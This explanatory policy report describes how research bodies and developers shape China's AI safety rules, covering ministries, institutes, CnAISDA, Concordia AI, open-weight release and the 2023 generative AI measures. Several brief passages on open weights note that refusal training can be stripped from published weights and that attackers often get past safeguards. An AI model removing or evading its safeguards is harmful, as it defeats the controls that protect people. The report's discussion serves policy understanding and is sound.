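# How research bodies and AI developers shape AI safety rules in China

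## How are AI safety rules made in China, and who outside government takes part?

China governs artificial intelligence (AI) through many separate instruments rather than a general AI statute. Since 2021 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, has led the writing of binding rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic images and video, chatbots and other generative services, and the labelling of AI-generated content. Technical standards, government plans and company pledges supplement these rules. Officials sign the binding texts, but much of the content comes from people who hold no government office: researchers at policy institutes, law professors, consultants, and staff at developers (the companies and laboratories that train AI models).

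The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and the early rules dealt mostly with its political side, especially online content. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a 2026 guide to the Chinese bureaucracy, Matt Sheehan writes that over roughly two years the CAC and the bodies under it have begun to address psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and the loss of human control over AI systems. Specialists call the gravest dangers from the most capable models frontier risks. Over the same period, Chinese developers became leading publishers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Regulators used to supervising online services now had to decide how to handle models that run outside the developer's control.

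### The instruments, in order of force

The *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China (Amended in 2023)* ranks the statutes of the National People's Congress (NPC), the legislature, above the administrative regulations of the State Council, the cabinet, and ranks both above the rules of individual ministries. A separate statute, the Standardization Law, governs standards, and anything ranked below standards relies on persuasion.

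| Instrument | Who issues it | Can the state punish a breach? | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | NPC or its Standing Committee | Yes | None specific to AI |
| Administrative regulation | State Council | Yes | Regulations on technology imports and exports, the basis for export control lists |
| Plan or opinion | State Council, sometimes with the Party's Central Committee | No direct penalty for companies | AI development plan (2017), "AI+" initiative (2025) |
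| Ministerial measures | CAC and ministries | Yes | Measures on generative AI services (2023) |
| Mandatory national standard | Ministries organise the drafting; the State Council or a body it authorises approves | Yes | Labelling of AI-generated content |
| Recommended national standard | The national standards authority, from committee drafts | Not on its own | Security requirements for generative AI services |
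| Technical framework | Standards committees and technical agencies | No | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (2025) |
| Voluntary commitment | Developers, usually through an industry body | No | Safety pledges through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance |
| Expert draft law | Scholars | No | Zhejiang University's proposed AI law (2026) |

An AI law has been on the agenda for years but has not been passed. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, thought a draft could appear in late 2023 or 2024, since the State Council had just announced preparations for one. The State Council's work plans for 2023 and 2024 both listed a draft. The 2025 plan replaced it with a vaguer promise to advance legislation for AI's sound development, as the law professor Zhang Linghan pointed out in a commentary quoted by Geopolitechs, a site on Chinese technology policy.

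A comprehensive AI law returned to China's official agenda in 2026. In March the legislature promised to step up research on AI legislation but did not promise a bill, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* (2026). The State Council went further in May with a plan to accelerate comprehensive AI legislation, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). An official of the state planning agency repeated the promise on 3 November, and Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), published the next day, noted that China still had no national AI statute. Once a bill is finished, the usual three readings take six to fourteen months, according to NPC Observer, a site that tracks the legislature.

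China therefore regulates AI safety mainly through ministerial measures. NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023) explains that cabinet-level departments, and those agencies directly under the State Council that have regulatory authority, have long had the power to issue them. A 2023 amendment made clear that other bodies may also do so where a national law provides for it. The measures can create only modest penalties, mainly warnings, orders to correct and limited fines. Heavier penalties come from statutes to which the measures refer, such as the Cybersecurity Law. Recent ministerial measures include the provisional ones that the CAC and four other agencies issued on 10 April 2026 for AI services that simulate a human personality and keep up an emotional exchange with the user. A University of Cologne blog describes these as the first national regulation anywhere devoted to such services.

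Non-binding instruments matter largely because officials can later make them binding, in practice or in law. A recommended standard is voluntary, but a regulator can assess a company's paperwork against it, and few companies will then ignore it. The Ministry of Science and Technology promoted ethics reviews for sensitive research early on, and by 2025, as Sheehan recounts, they had become a regulation, with a different ministry in the lead.

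However, an instrument's rank doesn't reliably indicate how strict it is. Angela Huyue Zhang (2024), a legal scholar, argues that the generative AI measures and various local AI laws offer the Chinese public little protection and have served mainly to signal support for the industry. The drafting history partly supports her argument. The April 2023 draft required providers to ensure that training data and outputs were "true and accurate", which no developer of language models could guarantee, and the final version was much less restrictive.

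### The ministries

Five bodies share most of the work.

- The CAC drafts and enforces most binding AI rules. It also serves as the office of a Communist Party commission on cyberspace, which Xi Jinping's chief of staff now chairs, and it oversees TC260, the committee that writes cybersecurity and AI safety standards.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) promotes industrial uses of AI, co-signs the CAC's rules and does much of the technical work behind them through its subordinate institutes.
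- The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) led early AI planning and ethics guidance; since a reorganisation in 2023 it has mainly advised the leadership on scientific strategy.
- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, coordinates AI policy across ministries.
- The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) administers controls on technology exports, and in October 2026 it proposed extending them to the weights of some advanced models, as The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reported.

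Outsiders only partly understand how these bodies deal with one another, and Sheehan calls parts of his own account informed speculation. The leadership apparently gave the NDRC its coordinating job after ChatGPT appeared, but never announced it, and he could not confirm how the coordination works. The visible sign of this role is that the NDRC has been the second signatory on key regulations since mid-2023.

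MOFCOM's entry shifts the issue to export controls, which apply to technology that leaves the country, whereas the CAC's generative AI measures apply to services offered to the public in China. A weight file on a public website leaves the country as soon as someone abroad downloads it.

### The policy funnel

Sheehan's "policy funnel" is a model of how a concern becomes a rule. He built it by breaking finished regulations into their terms and requirements, then tracing these back to the people and debates they came from. The funnel has four layers. The top layer is real-world roots, such as a new technology or a public scandal. The second is Xi's priorities and Party ideology, which determine whether leaders see a problem and what sort of problem they see. In the third, which Sheehan calls the "world of ideas", scholars, think tanks, journalists and corporate lobbyists argue over solutions.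 In the last, the Party and state bureaucracies turn some of those solutions into the text of a regulation.

The regulation on recommendation algorithms shows how groups inside and outside government shape a rule. Sheehan's *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024) starts with Toutiao, a news app whose algorithms chose what each reader saw and so weakened the Party's hold on the public agenda. Between 2017 and 2020, regulators took stopgap measures and asked policy analysts and technical bodies to study the options. In 2020, a magazine article about food delivery riders, which drew on research by labour sociologists, caused an outcry over algorithms that set dangerous delivery times. Within a year, regulators had added protections for such workers to the planned regulation, although their original concern was news. The CAC published the draft alone on 27 August 2021. MIIT, the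 Ministry of Public Security and the market regulator co-signed the final text on 31 December, and the rules took effect on 1 March 2022.

Within the bureaucracy, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) typically followed the same steps in the cases Sheehan studied. It gets an issue in front of the Party leadership, drafts a regulation once the leadership approves the topic, borrows experts from institutes under other ministries, and brings those ministries in as co-signatories at the end. Companies can also influence the rules. Tencent popularised the neutral term "deep synthesis" to replace "deepfakes", and the 2022 regulation on synthetic media adopted it.

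Sheehan warns that the layers are porous and the process is often ad hoc, with proposals moving back and forth between layers. The method also starts from finished rules, so it misses most of the ideas that officials discarded. It can show that outsiders sometimes succeed, but not how often. All of his cases are CAC rules about online content. He attributes the unusually open debate over them partly to the technical nature of the subject and partly to its novelty, and notes that the room for debate shrinks as an issue becomes more politically sensitive. Export controls on a strategic technology may well leave less room for debate.

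### Degrees of distance from the state

The organisations outside the ministries that contribute ideas to China's AI rules vary in how close they are to government. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank under MIIT, and its experts have worked closely with the CAC on AI rules. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has state funding but sits outside the ministries. The Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua, a public university, studies regulation abroad and makes recommendations for China. Its dean, Xue Lan, has also chaired an expert committee on AI governance connected to MOST. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) has companies among its members, but CAICT runs its secretariat. Concordia AI is a private AI safety consultancy in Beijing.

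DeepSeek, the Hangzhou start-up whose R1 model unsettled investors worldwide in January 2025, is privately owned. The government still has influence over private developers. They must complete a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before launching a public AI service that could influence public opinion, and they work in an industry the government actively supports.

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is an association of existing organisations, including CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and debuted around the Paris AI summit of February 2025. According to Sheehan, foreign contacts told China in 2024 that it would need its own AI safety institute even to be considered for a new international network of such institutes. Parts of the bureaucracy competed to own the new body. The resulting association is not formally part of the government, though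 Sheehan and others heard that it comes under the NDRC. He finds it unclear whether the association has any power beyond that of its members.

Closeness to a ministry gives an institute access, but it also makes the institute's influence harder to establish. If CAICT recommends something and MIIT adopts it, an outsider cannot easily tell whether the institute persuaded the ministry or the ministry had asked for the recommendation. The influence of some academics is similarly unclear. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) features two legal scholars on the planned legislation, one from Peking University and one from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, itself a state institution. They may be shaping official thinking or explaining it to the public. The evidence of outside influence is stronger when a proposal can be traced to a source further from the ministries,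 as with Tencent's vocabulary and the sociologists' work on delivery riders.

### Open weights, and why release is final

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine its output for a given input. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), defines an open-weight model as one whose weights are free to download, use and modify. Many people reserve "open source" for models whose developers also share the training data and code, which few do. With the weights alone, a user can run and alter a model but cannot inspect its training data or repeat the training. In Chinese, the word *kaiyuan* often covers both kinds of model. This ambiguity could have legal consequences, because MOFCOM's proposal offers streamlined procedures for exports that involve open-source AI.

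A developer that keeps its weights private runs the model on servers it controls, so it can watch for abuse, suspend an account, add a filter or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, other people hold complete copies on their own machines. The developer can delete its download page, but it cannot remove those copies or force a correction onto them. It also cannot count them, because, as Meinhardt and colleagues point out, no central source records where open models run. Partial figures suggest rapid spread. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, 63% of new derivative models in September 2025 were based on Chinese models.

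Safeguards are also weaker after release. Some, such as filters and usage monitoring, are separate programs on the developer's servers, and anyone who runs the model elsewhere can leave them out. Others come from training the model to refuse dangerous requests. That behaviour is stored in the weights, so anyone with the skill to modify them can weaken or remove it. *Beyond the binary*, a report on open-weight AI by the European think tank CFG, concludes that nobody can contain such models after release and that neither existing regulation nor existing safeguards can contain the resulting systemic risks.

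Keeping weights private does not guarantee safety either. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. A developer with private weights can still respond after such a failure. The same update put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If that gap holds, a dangerous capability found today only in a company's monitored, closed model could within a year be in an open-weight model that anyone can copy.

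Open-weight models are difficult for Chinese regulators partly because the CAC's filings and security assessments assume an identifiable provider that runs a service and can change it on request. That system does not reach people abroad who run a downloaded model. Tests and conditions are fully effective only before the weights are released, so two ideas in the Chinese debate, staged release and tiered governance, are especially important. Under staged release, a developer first offers a model through a controlled service and publishes the weights after further tests. Tiered governance sets stricter conditions for more capable or sensitive models.

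## Which research bodies and consultancies advise on AI safety, and how do they reach officials?

Staged release and tiered governance both need someone to judge how dangerous a model is before its weights are made public. In China, much of the expertise for this is in a few state-backed institutes. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024) looked for Chinese bodies whose work resembled that of the AI safety institutes, the government units that Britain and the United States created in late 2023 to test advanced models. It named five as the most promising partners for foreign institutes: CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and the standards committee TC260. The search covered only bodies close to the state, and CnAISDA did not yet exist. The table leaves out TC260 and adds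 CnAISDA and Concordia AI.

| Body | Legal status | Funding or backing, as far as known | Leading people |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAICT | Public institution under MIIT | MIIT | Wei Liang (vice-president), Wei Kai |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed research institution | Government support, alongside commercial activity | Zhou Bowen (director) |
| BAAI | Research institution | Beijing city government and the science ministry | Huang Tiejun (dean) and Zhang Hongjiang (chairman) in 2024 |
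| Institute for AI International Governance | Institute within a public university | Tsinghua University | Xue Lan (dean), Fu Ying (honorary chair) |
| CnAISDA | Network of existing institutions, formally outside government | No budget of its own in 2025; reported link to the NDRC | No director announced at launch; Fu Ying speaks for it |
| Concordia AI | Certified social enterprise | Consulting fees from companies; says it takes no government money | Brian Tse (chief executive) |

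### What the institutes do

CAICT has evaluated AI products as a third party since 2018. Its Fangsheng platform checks model outputs for gender bias, violent content and offences against "public order and morality". Elmgren and Guest think two of its other test categories, "appeals for rights" and "anti-human inclinations", may reflect concern about losing control of AI. Chinese companies can register for CAICT's safety assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. CAICT therefore tests models from the industry whose alliance it runs. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a summary from the think tank that published Elmgren and Guest's study, says CAICT probably has a high degree of influence over the industry.

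The Shanghai AI Laboratory trains its own models, the InternLM family, and runs OpenCompass, a widely used platform for comparing models from many developers. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) argue that building large models gives the laboratory engineering knowledge that outside testers lack. They also see a conflict of roles, because the laboratory develops models, does business, receives government support and may evaluate its competitors. They found little public evidence that it can demand early access to models from Alibaba or DeepSeek, or that its findings affect regulatory approval. This is a serious weakness for open-weight models, because if a developer does not cooperate, the laboratory can examine a model only after its weights are public.

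BAAI also trains large models, but it has contributed to safety mainly by bringing people together. Its annual conference in Beijing included a full forum on AI safety in both 2023 and 2024, with speakers such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. BAAI also co-hosted the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists have signed joint warnings about extreme risks. It has contributed to at least three national standards, but Elmgren and Guest could not tell whether the two most relevant ones dealt with safety because they could not obtain the drafts. In March 2025 the United States put BAAI on its Entity List, which bars American organisations from trading with it or transferring technology to it. The listing makes BAAI a riskier host for foreign researchers, though it does not forbid conversation.

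Tsinghua's institute organises an international forum on AI governance, takes part in unofficial dialogues with foreign experts, and has recently worked on international standards for evaluating models. It does no technical testing. Graylin and colleagues see a division of labour emerging, in which Shanghai develops the means of testing models and Beijing decides which risks to test for, although BAAI, in Beijing, also runs an evaluation platform.

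### How CnAISDA came about

The idea of a Chinese safety institute came from scientists and former officials who were already meeting foreign colleagues. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) reconstructed the story in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, using dozens of interviews and a survey of Chinese documents. Their account starts with the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, where China signed a declaration on frontier risks and Britain and the United States announced their institutes. At BAAI's conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists warmed to the idea of an institute of their own after remarks by the physicist Max Tegmark. The following month, Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist and China's only Turing Award winner, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, publicly called for one (ChinaTalk, *Where's China's AI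 Safety Institute?*).

Also in July 2024, the Party's Third Plenum, a meeting that set economic and social policy for the next five years, called for a system to supervise AI safety. Some took this as a sign that the leadership might back an AI safety institute, though the text did not mention one. Several groups then put themselves forward. New bodies with "AI safety" in their names opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese institute. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had already announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June. In September he showed the United Nations a slide about a research network with almost the same name as the network that eventually emerged.

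Meanwhile the international network of safety institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. It had ten initial members, and China was not among them, though individual Chinese experts joined some sessions. China's answer appeared online shortly before the Paris summit of February 2025. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) listed eight members:

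- BAAI
- CAICT
- the China Center for Information Industry Development, another institute under MIIT
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- Peking University
- the Shanghai AI Laboratory
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- Tsinghua University

The list included the China Center for Information Industry Development, which had done little work on AI, but not the new safety bodies set up in Beijing and Shanghai. Singer and colleagues suggest that the center may provide administrative support, as it does for industry associations, or may be there to argue for development among members concerned with safety.

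The association's main purpose was to include China in discussions from which it had been absent. Its website, which was only in English, described its job as representing China in dialogue with similar bodies abroad. Even the order of words in its name depends on the audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese. At its launch, a side event of the Paris summit, the association circulated a statement calling for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that might threaten human survival. The statement also called for the international community to be able to curb the spread and operation of dangerous models. The Chinese wording is closer to "distribution and operation", which would naturally cover publishing model weights, although neither version mentions open models. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs and the association's most visible advocate,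 stressed the benefits of openness instead in a newspaper article on the launch. She conceded that open-source models may be easier to misuse but argued, against Yoshua Bengio, that openness makes problems easier to find. Bengio has warned about releasing the most powerful models.

CnAISDA lacks most of what makes a government safety institute useful at home. Britain's institute started with £50 million a year and over 100 full-time staff, and it tests models for abilities such as helping a novice launch a cyberattack. In June 2025 CnAISDA appeared to have no separate staff, research teams or budget. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a follow-up by the same authors published in AI Frontiers a few months later, still found no dedicated resources but reported that an NDRC official had publicly confirmed government backing. The official's confirmation lends some support to the second-hand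 accounts of a tie to the NDRC.

Analysts disagree about why China chose such a thin structure. Singer and colleagues think that a network spared the government from choosing among rival institutions. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* is more sceptical. It describes a loose network without a secretariat and suggests that the government may not have settled on an approach. Both explanations could be true. By July 2026 Graylin and colleagues thought that foreigners had been wrong to look for a single institute, because several organisations now shared the work. That is fair for research, but a network of evaluators still needs someone with the power to require a test. Elmgren and Guest judged that if anyone blocked a model's deployment over safety, it would probably be the CAC.

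### The channels of advice

Scholars have better access to officials than company executives do. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (Sheehan, 2024) reports that academics fill the government's advisory bodies and officials consult them on policy, while business leaders are less eager and less able than their American counterparts to shape public debate. Some of these routes to officials leave more evidence than others.

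Some of the clearest evidence of how research bodies reach officials comes from their seats on expert committees. In September 2021 Xue Lan's committee at the science ministry published ethical norms that included a call to keep AI always under human control. Two years later almost the same words appeared in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping introduced. The committee may have been the source, although the idea was also common abroad by then. Other committees have had different priorities. BAAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory supplied the two vice-chairs of an AI security committee formed in October 2023 under a national cybersecurity association. That committee later published the first officially promoted corpus of Chinese text, which is mainly useful for training models.

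Commissioned research is harder to trace. The best documented case is the set of studies that regulators requested before the rules on recommendation algorithms. Research on frontier risks is usually published without any record of whether officials requested it. For example, in January 2024 a researcher at the Development Research Center, the State Council's think tank, published an article on the biosecurity risks of language models. The article shows that someone close to the cabinet was thinking about the subject, but not whether an official had requested the work.

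The influence of internal memoranda is even harder to trace because they stay inside the system. Neither Sheehan nor Singer and colleagues identify a memorandum that shaped an AI safety policy, so any claim that one did is an inference. The closest public equivalent is an article written for Party readers. Gao Wen, a computer scientist who heads a state laboratory in Shenzhen, published two such articles in late 2023, in newspapers under the Central Party School and the Party's publicity department. Zhou, Ng and Tse (2024) write in *The State of AI Safety in China*, a Concordia AI report, that he raised the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) could lead to human extinction.

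Advisers get closest to an official text when they join the group that drafts it. TC260's new working group on AI safety, which drafts safety standards for AI models, held its first meeting on 31 March 2026. Its chair is Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which trains models itself. According to *AI Safety in China #26*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, the vice-chairs include Wei Kai of CAICT and people from the national cybersecurity response centre and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. At the meeting, Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks.

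Briefings to the leadership are rare. In 2018 Gao Wen lectured the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making group, at a "collective study session" on AI. As of August 2024, he was the only scientist to have led a session on AI. The Politburo held its second in April 2025. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. Singer and colleagues take this language as a sign that the people behind CnAISDA may be influencing the leadership. The language is suggestive evidence at most, because many others were giving similar warnings by then.

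Conferences are the most public channel and the hardest to assess, because they show that advisers and officials had the chance to talk but rarely what the officials took away from them. Xi gave the keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, his first there, and discussed keeping AI safe and controllable. One leading safety researcher joked to Triolo that he could have written Xi's safety remarks himself. Zhou Bowen presented a system for testing models throughout their development. Concordia AI brought him and Xue Lan together with Bengio and the UN technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, at its own forum, where the subjects included open weights. The World Internet Conference offers a more direct route to the main regulator, the CAC, which hosts it. Its expert committee has proposed a UN-centred framework for frontier AI, according to *AI Safety in China #24*.

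### Concordia AI

Concordia AI calls itself China's only social enterprise devoted to AI safety and governance. In 2024, it said that it advises on policy in China, builds up the country's technical safety research and promotes international cooperation. It also said that it had no government or political affiliation or funding and had received consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. It disclosed the fees as a potential conflict of interest and said the consulting was unrelated to its report. It did not name the companies, so readers cannot check whether its reports assess its own clients.

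Concordia AI has worked with several state-backed bodies. It served as deputy chief expert of the safety governance committee in AIIA, the industry alliance. In March 2024 it and CAICT invited companies to submit examples of good practice in managing frontier risks. It co-hosted the safety forum at BAAI's 2023 conference, and in 2025 it published a risk management framework with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It also runs a platform that monitors the risks of leading models, and it co-wrote *Responsible Open-Sourcing of Foundation Models*, an early report on open weights.

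These partnerships bring Concordia AI into contact with people who advise ministries, but they don't show that any ministry adopted its ideas. Tencent's wording appears in the synthetic-media rules, while no similar evidence links Concordia AI to a binding rule. Its influence on voluntary practice is more plausible, because in that area it helped write the documents or collect the examples.

Concordia AI's work explaining China to foreigners is better documented. Brian Tse attended the Bletchley summit and gave other participants the first *State of AI Safety in China* report, from October 2023. Concordia AI later briefed more than a dozen organisations on the report, and those it names, including the Brookings Institution and Google DeepMind, are all foreign. Kwan Yee Ng, a co-author of the 2024 edition, worked on the first International AI Safety Report and is also listed as a contributor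 to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

The 107-slide 2024 edition is best known for finding that Chinese researchers had published nearly 15 papers a month on frontier AI safety over the previous six months, up from about six a month in the seven months before. It also identified 11 leading research groups, mostly at universities. A group qualified if one of its members was among the last two or three authors, where those who guide a project are usually listed, on at least three relevant papers. Zhou, Ng and Tse excluded work on smaller models and called their measures of research quality, such as prizes and citations, incomplete and out of date. Paper counts can show growing scientific interest, but not whether developers changed how they train or release models. The report also found that industry associations still concentrated on content and data security.

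Concordia AI published the 2026 edition on 14 July, three days before the Shanghai conference opened, along with an interactive website, according to the archive of its *AI Safety in China* newsletter. Foreign analysts rely heavily on Concordia AI's publications. Elmgren and Guest, for example, used them as one of their main English-language sources when they searched for Chinese safety bodies. So when a foreign study agrees with Concordia AI, the agreement may partly reflect a shared source.

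### What they can say in public

Chinese experts have issued stark warnings despite their dependence on the state. Yao told the 2024 World AI Conference that if people did nothing about advanced AI, "we are going to be eliminated". Xi has also praised Yao's scientific work in a public letter. The Party's own press published Gao's articles on extinction. Such warnings may be acceptable partly because they concern a future technology and need not criticise any current official or policy.

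The limits are easier to see in how the institutes define and rank risks. BAAI's FlagEval platform tests whether a model helps with cyberattacks, but its safety category also covers content that "maliciously slanders the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party). *AI Safety in China #24* reported that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the danger of losing control of advanced AI but rated it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. Many independent experts elsewhere would agree with that ranking, so it is weak evidence of political pressure, though it does fit official priorities. Sheehan notes that advisers often invoke a Party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. University presidents are generally also Party officials, and research priorities at Tsinghua and elsewhere tend to follow national goals.

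Advisers also have reason to choose topics that matter to officials. Contacts close to the regulators told Graylin in July 2026 that safety in practice meant security and control of information. He concluded that proposals about loss of control were unlikely to make much progress, but that proposals to stop criminals or terrorists from using AI in cyber, biological or chemical attacks might. Triolo, reporting from the same conference, saw officials beginning to think more broadly about safety.

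Some subjects are largely missing from the institutes' safety work. Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, criticises the governance model that China promotes abroad for giving little attention to non-governmental actors and making no commitment to rights such as access to information. Concordia AI left military AI, including autonomous weapons, out of its 2024 report and described this as a matter of focus. That may be the whole explanation, since plenty of Western safety research also excludes military AI. An outsider can't tell from an omission alone whether it reflects self-censorship or an ordinary choice of topic.

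Advisory bodies seem able to question whether releasing open-weight models is safe. Fu Ying defended open models, in line with the national interest in their spread, but on 30 September 2026 Concordia AI published an article in English headed "China is open-sourcing its best AI models. Is that safe?"

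## What does binding law already require of a developer that publishes model weights?

In September 2026, when Concordia AI asked whether publishing China's best models was safe, Chinese law did not require developers to answer that question before publishing model weights. The binding AI rules apply to services, such as a chatbot, an app or a paid interface that lets other companies' software use a model. Running a service brings many duties, but a developer that only publishes weights has very few.

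### The 2023 Interim Measures

The central text is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the CAC and six other agencies issued in July 2023. It took effect on 15 August, and AGORA, an archive of AI laws, carries an English translation. Article 2 covers anyone who uses generative AI to offer the public in mainland China a service that produces text, images, audio, video or other content. It exempts companies, universities and other organisations that research, develop or use the technology without offering such a service to the mainland public. A bank that runs downloaded weights only for its own staff therefore needs no filing under the Measures. An official question-and-answer sheet on the Measures repeated the exemption. It listed false information, misuse of personal information, data security and bias as examples of the problems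 behind the rules, but did not list frontier risks.

Article 22 defines a provider as an organisation or individual that uses the technology to offer content-generating services, including through programming interfaces "and other means". A developer that sells access to a model on its own servers is clearly a provider. Uploading weights is harder to classify, but the more natural reading is that it is not a content-generating service, because whoever downloads the file produces the content on their own machine. However, the exemption in Article 2 does not mention publishing weights, and the CAC has some room to argue that "other means" covers it.

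Article 9 makes providers legally responsible, as producers of online content, for what their models generate. Article 4 requires services to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and bans content such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model by further training or similar means, and report to the authorities. If a user uses the service to break the law, the provider must warn, restrict or cut off that user and keep the records.

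The Measures also regulate training. Under Article 7, providers must use data and base models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, have consent or another legal basis for using personal information, and work to improve the accuracy and diversity of their data. Article 19 requires them to explain to inspectors, on request, where the data came from. These duties apply to providers, so they would not cover a laboratory that trained a model but never offered it to the public as a service.

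Developers such as DeepSeek also run their own chatbots, and the weights they publish come from much the same training. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Chinese models already have some political discipline built into their weights at release. The rules on services have probably contributed to this, so they affect open-weight models indirectly, at least on political content.

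### How filing works

Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The phrase appeared in earlier internet rules on security assessment, which Li Jiaying and Xu Rongyuan quote in *一文浅析用户部署或使用DeepSeek等大模型AI需要注意的法律问题*, a law firm's guide to deploying DeepSeek's models. Those rules cover forums, chat groups, short videos and livestreams, as well as any other service that lets the public express opinions or could mobilise people to act. A chatbot fits this description less obviously than a forum, but the hundreds of completed filings suggest that regulators read the phrase broadly.

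Providers make two filings, one for the model and one for the algorithm. A Guangzhou city government guide to filing sets out both, and together with Article 17 it gives roughly this sequence:

1. The provider assesses the security of its service and submits the model filing to the provincial office of the CAC.
2. The provincial office passes the submission up to the national CAC.
3. If the submission succeeds, the CAC publishes the filing number on its website.
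4. Within ten working days of starting the service, the provider also files its algorithm through an online system. It supplies a letter of commitment, an account of how it meets its responsibility for algorithm safety, a self-assessment report and the information that the CAC will make public.
5. The provider amends or cancels the algorithm filing if the service changes or closes.

The model filing works more like a permit than a notification, because a provider must complete it before launch. In February 2026 Beijing officials announced that they had cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

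Apps that directly call a model already on the CAC's list go through a lighter procedure, registration, which local offices handle. By 28 February 2026, 796 services had completed filing and 481 apps or functions had registered, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*.

A model that runs on the user's own device can still need a filing. In July 2026 the CAC announced that seven generative AI services that run on phones had completed their filings, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's monthly digest. The requirement depends on whether a company offers the model to the public as a service. A phone maker that builds a model into its handsets does this more clearly than a developer that only publishes weights.

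### What the later rules add

The *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) have applied since 1 September 2025. They bind online services that fall under the rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media or generative AI. Article 4 requires a visible or audible notice on the content. Article 5 requires a hidden label in the file's metadata that contains the provider's name or code and a reference number. A mandatory national standard from February 2025 defines both kinds of label in detail, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards.

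The software around a model, not the weights, usually adds these labels, so someone who generates an image with a downloaded model may get an unlabelled file. When such a file reaches a social media or video platform, Article 6 of the labelling rules applies. A platform that finds no hidden label but detects traces of AI generation must mark the file as suspected AI content.

Article 10 is broader than the rest and prohibits anyone from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding a label, or supplying tools for doing so. Supplying a program built to strip labels clearly breaks this rule, but publishing an ordinary open-weight model probably does not, since the model doesn't remove labels. The hidden label is also of limited use for tracing open-weight models, because Article 5 requires it to name the service provider but not the underlying model.

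The new Article 20 of the amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, deals with AI but is addressed to the state and requires nothing specific of a developer that publishes model weights. According to Library of Congress' *China* (2026), it commits the state to support basic research, algorithms, training data resources and computing power. Some members of the legislature's standing committee, local governments and members of the public had asked for a provision on AI, according to Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*. Their proposals included risk prevention as well as support for innovation.

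The amendment's higher fines matter more to companies, because Article 21 of the Interim Measures takes its penalties from the Cybersecurity Law and other laws. The maximum fine for an ordinary network operator that neglects its cybersecurity duties rose from 100,000 yuan to 2 million yuan (about US$286,000) if the consequences are grave, such as a large data leak. This is a much greater risk for a company running a chatbot than for a developer that only publishes model weights. The law also now covers any conduct abroad that endangers China's cybersecurity. It could apply to a foreigner who attacked Chinese systems with a downloaded Chinese model, but the target would be the attacker, not the model's developer.

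The rules on human-like interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026 and cover products such as AI companions. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that providers must submit a safety assessment to the provincial CAC office before launch, and again when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The law firm thinks research and internal use probably fall outside the rules.

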